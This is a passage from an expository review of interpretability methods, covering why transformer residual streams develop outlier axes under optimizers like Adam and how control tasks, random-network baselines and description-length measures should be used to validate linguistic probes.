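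In the same study, Brown and colleagues tested whether two separately trained networks end up with the same axes. They paired the networks' units for the best overall match and measured how well the pairs agreed. For all but the narrowest networks, two networks with random weights agreed more than two trained ones did. If two trained networks had an average correlation of 0.3, comparing that with zero would suggest that training had made their units more alike, even if two untrained networks reached 0.4. De Varda and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the score for rotated axes. In untrained networks, this left the original axes with almost no advantage over rotated ones.

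Networks can also inherit their axes from shared weights. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new random start, the later units of the two networks agreed much more closely. Similarly, Sweeney found that language models fine-tuned from the same model kept 96 to 100 percent of their units in the same positions. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate training runs, even the best reordering with sign flips predicted activations worse than guessing the mean (R² = −0.72), while a fitted rotation reached an R² of 0.15. A test for recurring axes therefore needs networks that share no early weights.

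### The search for the cause of outliers

In theory, the residual stream has no special axes, but Tim Dettmers found that certain units in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports the same phenomenon in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 units sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value, and kurtosis was far above 3, the value for a normal distribution.

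They first suspected LayerNorm, because its mean subtraction and gains depend on the axes. They replaced it with a normalization that has one gain for all units and no mean subtraction. The model performed just as well and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme, so LayerNorm didn't cause the effect in this model.

The next possible explanation was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might do better if it kept large features in separate units. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating all the weights of the model with the new normalization. Although the rotation could not change the loss in exact arithmetic, the test was still useful because any change would have to come from rounding. The loss changed by much less than the difference between two random seeds.

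Rounding might still matter during training, so two networks were trained with rotations wherever a block reads or writes the residual stream. The first used the same fixed rotation at every point, and the second used a different rotation at each point. Both learned as well as the original network. In the first network, the outliers disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared once the activations had been rotated back for a block to read.

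Most of that result was also forced. A shared rotation cancels at every read, so in exact arithmetic the network trains exactly as it would without one. Only rounding in the stored residual stream could have made a difference, and it evidently didn't. The result was less predetermined for the network with different rotations, because its blocks no longer shared a set of axes. Its activations showed only slight outliers at the blocks' inputs. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the outliers arise mainly when all the layers use the same coordinates.

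The remaining candidate was Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, so its updates depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues concluded only tentatively that Adam was the cause, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination and had not trained a model with another optimizer.

### What happens without Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the weights rotates its steps in the same way, as with the linear probe. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes et al., 2024) proves that this also holds for SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients. If the starting weights favor no direction, every rotated version of the trained network is as likely as the original. The residual stream's native axes can then be special only by chance, and its average kurtosis should be about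 3.

The argument assumes that the architecture and the arithmetic also treat all directions alike. Real networks may violate this, so outliers could have appeared under SGD too, in which case Adam would not have been the main cause. A direct test used a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam, but the same architecture stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. The two models reached the same loss, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, so their training histories were very different.

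In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated basis, and rotates the step back. Like Adam, it scales each direction separately, but it uses random directions instead of the native ones.

| Optimizer | Change to the architecture | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
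|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | None | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | None | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | None | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | None | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard attention | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One gain per unit | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

(The basic architecture has a single gain for all units and a modified attention function that lets a head attend to nothing. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps.)

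Models trained for equally long with Adam and OrthoAdam predicted text about equally well, but their kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3 with OrthoAdam. The direction of Adam's scaling, rather than slow training or a worse model, can explain this difference. RMSProp, which also scales each weight's update separately, produced outliers as well.

The last three rows show that Adam isn't the only possible cause. The effect of separate gains is easy to explain, since they act on individual units. The effect of standard attention is harder to explain, because attention weights apply to tokens rather than units and so can't single out an axis by themselves. Something else in that setup must have treated the units differently, and standard attention may have amplified the difference.

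Separate gains aren't necessary for outliers either. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared several kinds of normalization in transformers with about 130 million parameters. Outliers appeared with every kind, and kurtosis was highest with a kind of normalization that has no trainable weights.

### Muon and larger models

Muon, a newer optimizer, works with whole weight matrices instead of scaling each weight separately. It factors a matrix's gradient as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ contains the scales, and uses UVᵀ as the direction of the step. If a rotation turns G into RG, it turns U into RU and the step into RUVᵀ. The step rotates with the gradient, so the native axes have no special role in Muon. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that Shampoo and SOAP, which also work with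 whole matrices, can have a similar property when the data are rotated.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested Muon on larger models, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 361.35 when Muon trained every weight. It fell to 0.04 only in a design that combined Muon with changes to the architecture, which were a single gain per normalization layer and extra learned matrices next to the embedding and output layers. This design still used Adam for the embeddings, and the extra matrices spread any outliers across units.

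Two other comparisons with Muon used existing models or a later stage of training. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) measured sparsity as the sum of the units' absolute values divided by √d times the activation's length. This gives 0.5 for (8, 0, 0, 0) and 1 for (4, 4, 4, 4), which have the same length, so the measure depends on the axes. Models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, had much sparser activations than models trained with Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found a less consistent difference after distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. If earlier training had already given the models special axes, that might explain the mixed result, because an optimizer that favors no axes would not necessarily remove them.

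### Does Adam need the native axes?

Adam's dependence on coordinates can also affect how fast a network learns. Zhang and colleagues rotated the gradients before giving them to Adam and rotated the resulting steps back. They checked their implementation by running the same procedure with SGD, where rotation should not change training. With Adam, a rotation that mixed all the network's weights slowed training by 16 percent for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96 percent for a small vision transformer. It barely affected ResNet-50, an image classifier.

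This is compatible with the finding by Elhage and colleagues that rotated networks learned as well as the original. A rotation of the residual stream never mixes weights from different layers. In the matrices that read the stream, it mixes only weights leading to the same unit, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of mixing didn't slow learning in any of their networks. The native coordinates aren't the best ones for Adam, since GPT-2 learned faster when Zhang and colleagues repeatedly chose new coordinates based on the gradient's structure.

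Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels*, explain one way in which the coordinates matter. A convolution kernel is a k × k grid of weights that a network slides across an image. If all k² weights have gradients of the same sign, Adam moves each of them by about the learning rate η. Along the unit vector whose entries are all 1/k, the total movement is

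k² × η × (1/k) = kη.

If that direction were its own coordinate, Adam would move only η along it. The average of a 17 × 17 kernel therefore moves 17 times as far in the native coordinates, which can make training unstable. In a network that sharpens images, random coordinates gave slightly better results than native ones at this kernel size (30.53 against 30.40 decibels, where higher is better), and coordinates designed to isolate the average reached 30.60. Special native axes may therefore be a side effect of training rather than something that helps the network learn.

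These experiments identify causes of outliers in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which measurements on finished networks could not do. They don't yet explain why the axes of separately trained language models match slightly better than chance. With a rotation-equivariant optimizer and an architecture that treats all directions alike, the residual streams of two independently trained networks should have unrelated axes, and de Varda and colleagues' native advantage should average zero. To test whether Adam causes this match as well as the outliers, researchers could train several seeds with Adam and several with such an optimizer, then measure the native advantage in both groups.

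## How the controls compare when run side by side

Two controls run on the same activations can give conflicting results. Most of the evidence comes from part-of-speech probes, where several studies combined control tasks with random-network baselines.

### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a baseline that passes ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained LSTM. The table gives results, in percent, for the baseline and for ELMo's second layer.

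| Task | Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Part of speech | Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | Untrained LSTM | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | ELMo layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Untrained LSTM | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
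| Dependency edges | Bilinear | ELMo layer 2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

On dependency edges, the trained layer does better than the untrained network on both measures. On parts of speech, the two tie in accuracy, so with the random-network baseline alone, training would seem to have added nothing. But the linear probe was 10.5 points worse at learning random tags from the trained layer than from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the trained layer cannot rely on word identity the way probes on the untrained network do, and must use something that emerged in training.

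"Unable" is too strong, because the linear probe still got 65.2 percent of the random tags right, but the rest of the argument is sound. If both probes found the real tags by recognizing words, accuracy should have been lower on the layer where words are harder to recognize. It wasn't, so something else compensated. That may be information about the sentence, but training could also have moved nouns closer to other nouns, which would make tags easier to read and individual words harder to tell apart.

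Pimentel and colleagues treat the tie as a reason to use stronger probes. They argue that the linear probe's result shows only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo. But by their own theory, training could have changed only how accessible the information is, because an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct already contains it.

### Control tasks on a random network

In *Probing via Prompting*, Jiaoda Li, Ryan Cotterell and Mrinmaya Sachan ran the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. They used two ordinary probes and prompting, which places 200 trained vectors before the text and has the network produce the tag while its weights stay frozen.

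| Method | GPT-2 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Linear probe | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Hidden-layer probe | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Hidden-layer probe | Random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Prompting | Random | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

Control accuracy fell with all three methods when the network was random. Li and colleagues conclude that a control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results also support this conclusion, although their linear probe learned random tags better from the untrained LSTM than from ELMo's second layer. The two studies probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept the trained embeddings, which make words easy to tell apart, while Li and colleagues reset everything, including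 the embeddings. Li and colleagues also trained each method for only one pass through the data, which leaves little time to learn thousands of arbitrary tags from a random network's vectors.

The two controls give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which suggests that it memorizes the most. But it also has by far the lowest accuracy on the random network, barely above the 12.58 percent from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues rely on the random-network result and conclude that prompting learns little on its own.

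The table gives a reason to doubt that. The hidden-layer probe got 45.71 percent of the random tags right on the random network, so those activations identify many words. Prompting scored 7.66 percent on the same network, where guessing the most common tag scores 6.58 percent. Prompting relies on the network's own computation, and a random network computes almost nothing it can use, so a null result is nearly forced. On three of the paper's five tasks, prompting the random network scored exactly the same as guessing the most common answer. On the trained network, where prompting does work, it learned the random tags better than either probe.

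Running the control task on both the random and trained networks is more informative than using either control alone. On random GPT-2, the linear probe did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so memorizing words could account for nearly all of its accuracy. On trained GPT-2, it did 40.81 points better on real tags than on random ones. All three methods, including prompting, were more selective on the trained network.

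Control scores don't always vary this much. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two Pythia models through training and found that control scores changed very little compared with real ones. For many tasks, the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the curve of real scores and differed mainly in height. Using real scores instead of selectivity barely changed the study's counts of which of two training events came first. However, real scores alone could not have shown that selectivity was negative at every checkpoint on two tasks about sentence structure.

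A control task overturned a result in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which trained probes to recover an object's color from a model's activations. On one Llama model, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent for the control probe. The task has only about eight colors, so a probe could score well just by learning which colors appear as answers. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models, and the paper counted none of them as a success.

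### Description length against both controls

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov tested their measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, against both kinds of control. In their "online" version, the sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits, so the total is

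t₁ log₂K − (sum of log₂p over all later labels).

A probe that learns the task from few examples soon makes good predictions, so the code is short. In the other version, the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights and then whatever the probe gets wrong. The table shows this version for real tags and for Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
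|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at this layer and found that accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

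The longer code for random tags was partly guaranteed. If a text has 40,000 distinct words and each random tag carries about 4 bits, no code can average fewer than 160 kilobits, whatever the network represents. Real tags follow patterns, so they have no such minimum. The longer code for random tags therefore works as a positive control for the measure and isn't evidence about ELMo. The increase from 267 to 612 kilobits was not guaranteed, and it shows that words become harder to identify in later layers, which fits the drop in control accuracy.

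For the random-network baseline, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices. These matrices are rotations and reflections, but the LSTM applies nonlinear functions between them, so the probe's score could change. On part-of-speech tags from another dataset, first-layer accuracy was 97.8 percent for the trained network and 95.7 percent for the random one, and the codes took 209 and 273 kilobits, respectively.

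Voita and Titov argue that accuracy hides the difference between trained and random networks. Their argument is less convincing here than for control tasks, because the random network's error rate was nearly double the trained network's (4.3 against 2.2 percent), while its code was only 31 percent longer. The code for the embeddings alone was 483 kilobits long, so the random layers achieved about three quarters of the trained layer's reduction, presumably by mixing in information about neighboring words.

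Their finding that random networks need longer codes also has an exception. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code on the second layer was shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), although the online code was longer (65 against 55).

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' control functions amount to the same criterion. They replace accuracy with cross-entropy, the average number of bits per label under the probe's predictions. For real tags T and activations R, it equals

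H(T) − I(T; R) + E,

where E is the extra cost of an imperfect probe. For random tags C, it is H(C) − I(C; R) + E′. Subtracting the first from the second gives

I(T; R) − I(C; R) + E′ − E + constant.

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that random tags are independent of the activations, so I(C; R) is constant and drops out. For control functions, they likewise assume that the randomized activation contains no information about the real tag. Under these assumptions, both criteria estimate I(T; R), with errors of the same form.

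But the tags in a control task aren't independent of the activations. Each word keeps its random tag, so any activation that identifies the word also determines the tag. That is how a linear probe could predict 71.2 percent of the tags correctly from ELMo's first layer. The independence assumption holds when a researcher shuffles the tags of individual examples. Similarly, Pimentel and colleagues' fastText control keeps the identity of the word, which is highly informative about its part of speech. The proof therefore covers versions of the two controls that subtract a constant, and leaves out what the originals were designed to measure.

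Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria. They report that the rankings "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They argue that the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. But this shows that all these rankings are unstable, so it doesn't support the claim that the two criteria agree. Belinkov's review of probing repeats the claim that the criteria are nearly equivalent with more confidence than these results justify.

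### Which control bears on which claim

Adding controls doesn't help if all their results are fixed by construction. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) probed language models for associations with political parties and compared the probe with shuffled labels and random directions. Both controls scored near chance, which the paper cites as support for a meaningful signal, but they would have averaged about chance for any network. The paper's two regression baselines, trained on the same activations, were better controls because they could have matched the probe.

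The table sorts the main controls by claim. "Forced" means the control gives the same result whether or not the claim is true. "Decisive" means the control can contradict the claim, and a clean result rules out the most obvious rival explanation but does not prove the claim.

| Claim | Forced | Partly informative | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe did not memorize | Rotated activations with a retrained L2 probe; labels shuffled by example | Random network | Control task with one random label per word |
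| Training created the information | Rotated activations with a retrained L2 probe; labels shuffled by example | Control task | Random networks with the same probe and amount of data |
| The network uses it | Any control that only compares probe scores | Intervention compared with isotropic directions | Intervention compared with closely matched directions or features |
| The direction is specific | Average AUROC of random directions | Spread of random directions; covariance-matched directions | Directions from the same procedure without the property |
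| The native axes matter | Rotated activations with a retrained L2 probe; rotation that later weights cancel | Kurtosis before and after rotation | Best-unit match before and after rotation, as in the study by de Varda and colleagues |

Selectivity and random networks can disagree in the first two rows because they test different things. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was more selective than on the untrained network but barely more accurate. On the first layer, with dependency edges and a hidden-layer probe, training raised accuracy from 86.5 to 92.5 percent. Selectivity rose from −9.0 to −1.0 but stayed negative, so the probe still learned the random rules better than the grammar. Training clearly helped there, but the probe itself may have contributed much of the accuracy.

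Zare reports that the EEG network BIOT and a randomly initialized copy performed about equally well, which a control with shuffled labels could not have revealed. BIOT distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.836, and the copy reached 0.835. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 6.0 percentage points.

For the third row, Belinkov describes a more direct demonstration by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data where every example had the same value of a property. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Interventions are better evidence, but Eftekharizadeh says that a positive result has to beat a control with edits of comparable size, and that a negative result shows only that one intervention at one site showed no effect, since the information may take another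 route.

The fourth row shows why two studies give different impressions of probes for evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues found that random directions stayed near 0.5, which looks reassuring. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël built directions that carry no information about evaluation and scored them on a standard set of 400 prompts. These directions reproduced a substantial part of the scores in two published studies. The positive examples in that set are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the negative ones are real user requests, so surface form alone largely separates them. Random directions almost never line up with surface form, so they could not have exposed this problem.

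### Null, positive and consequence rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* proposes three numbers for judging any test that accepts or rejects a finding:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that it accepts. A test that rejects everything has a perfect null rate, but its positive rate is 0.
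- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that also pass a separate test of what the finding implies.

In the Pythia mapping experiment, a map passed the first test if either R² or CKA exceeded 0.5. The genuine map had a median R² of 0.82 and a median CKA of 0.61. Rotating it lowered R² to about −0.96 but did not lower CKA. Of the 20 nulls, 12 passed, giving a null rate of 0.60.

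The 0.60 rate follows almost entirely from the choice of nulls. Each of the four configurations had five nulls, four of which left CKA unchanged. Those four passed in the three configurations where the genuine map's CKA was above 0.5, so 12 of the 20 nulls passed. The fifth null, a map to a randomly initialized network, had a CKA of 0.03 and never passed. Including more rotations would have raised the rate, and including more random networks would have lowered it. The result shows that the test can't distinguish the genuine map from nulls that leave CKA unchanged, but it doesn't estimate how often the test would be wrong in practice.

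In a version with protein models, the test accepted all six positive controls, but only three of them are evidence that it recognizes genuine maps. Those three mapped a layer to its neighbor and could have failed. The other three mapped a layer to itself, which the paper describes as a code check that can't fail unless the code is broken.

The consequence rate comes from an experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The experimenters labeled each feature with the next token most overrepresented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This enrichment test rejected all 16 nulls, but the paper concedes that they are a weak check on it. None scored above 1.2, while the real features that some nulls imitated scored 137 to 187.

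To test the accepted labels, the experimenters subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream. If a label is right, this should hurt the prediction of the label's token more than other predictions. Of the 600 most enriched features, 405 had enough data and suitable controls. The ablation supported 45% of these, but only 0.5% of matched controls, which were features with similar activity but different labels. The controls could have passed too, because removing any active feature can disturb a model's predictions. Enrichment therefore carries information about what a feature does, although many accepted labels lack this support.

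The ablation test could have missed real effects, so the remaining 0.55 aren't necessarily mislabeled. As a positive control, the experimenters removed the direction that should most directly affect the labeled token. In one layer of Pythia-410M, this hurt the prediction of that token less than other predictions in 93 percent of cases, so the control couldn't validate the test there. In the two layers of Pythia-160M, where the control worked, the test detected 0.90 of the control directions and supported 0.40 of the features. Activating features where they are normally silent also supported some labels that ablation had not. At least one of the two interventions supported 0.70 of the 405 features.

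### Checking a control before relying on it

A researcher can find most vacuous controls before running them, in four steps:

1. List the changes that leave the method's result the same, and discard any control that makes only such a change.
2. Write down what the control should show if the claim is true, and what it should show if a named rival explanation is true.
3. Plant a case where the rival is true by construction, and confirm that the control fails there.
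4. Repeat the control with new random draws and report the spread as well as the average.

Suppose a researcher trains an L2-penalized logistic probe to tell whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The data contain 100 noun forms, half of them plural, each with 15 training sentences and 5 test sentences. The probe is 91 percent accurate. The researcher claims that the probe decodes grammatical number from the activations, and the rival explanation is that it memorized each noun form's label.

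Of the researcher's three controls, only assigning one random label per noun is worth running as evidence, because the results of the other two are forced. Rotating the activations and retraining the probe will give 91 percent again, and shuffling the labels of individual sentences will give about 50 percent. Checking for forced results would also have helped in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), where the language model Claude tried to work out from a small network's weights what task the network had learned. The experimenters reordered the hidden units, which doesn't change the network's function, and later judged this control "close to trivial". Their untrained networks were a better control, because Claude could have confidently named a task where there was none.

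For the second step, the researcher predicts that random labels per noun will score close to 91 percent if the probe can memorize nouns and close to 50 percent if it can't. Naming the alternative explanation matters because a control tests only the one it simulates. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends reporting that explanation, along with the level at which the researcher measured it, such as new sentences or new people.

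The researcher plants a failure by replacing each activation with a random vector that is the same for every occurrence of a noun, plus a little noise, so that the vectors carry only the noun's identity. The probe should learn the random labels easily from these vectors. If it stays near 50 percent, perhaps because the penalty is too strong for this task, a low control score on the real activations would be uninformative. A random-network baseline can also score low because of how it was trained. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a pretrained network and a random one at the same learning rate leaves the random one undertrained, which exaggerates the benefit of pretraining.

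Finally, the researcher draws new random labels 99 times. Suppose the control averages 58 percent and never exceeds 71. The p-value is (1 + 0)/(99 + 1), or 0.01. The researcher has to estimate the spread from these repetitions, not from the number of test sentences. If the probe tends to get all five sentences for a noun right or wrong together, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, as for 100 coin tosses. Treating the 500 sentences as independent would give a standard deviation of only 2.2 points.

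If the researcher had picked the best of 30 layers for the real probe, each repetition of the control would also have to pick its best layer, since the highest of many chance scores is above average. A stricter control can change the conclusion. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses, and 40 looked at least somewhat positive. About 27 survived their first null control, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one.

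In the example, memorizing nouns can't explain most of the 91 percent, but the network could still produce that result by storing each noun form's number in a fixed vector. The researcher could test this with nouns such as "sheep", whose number depends on the rest of the sentence.
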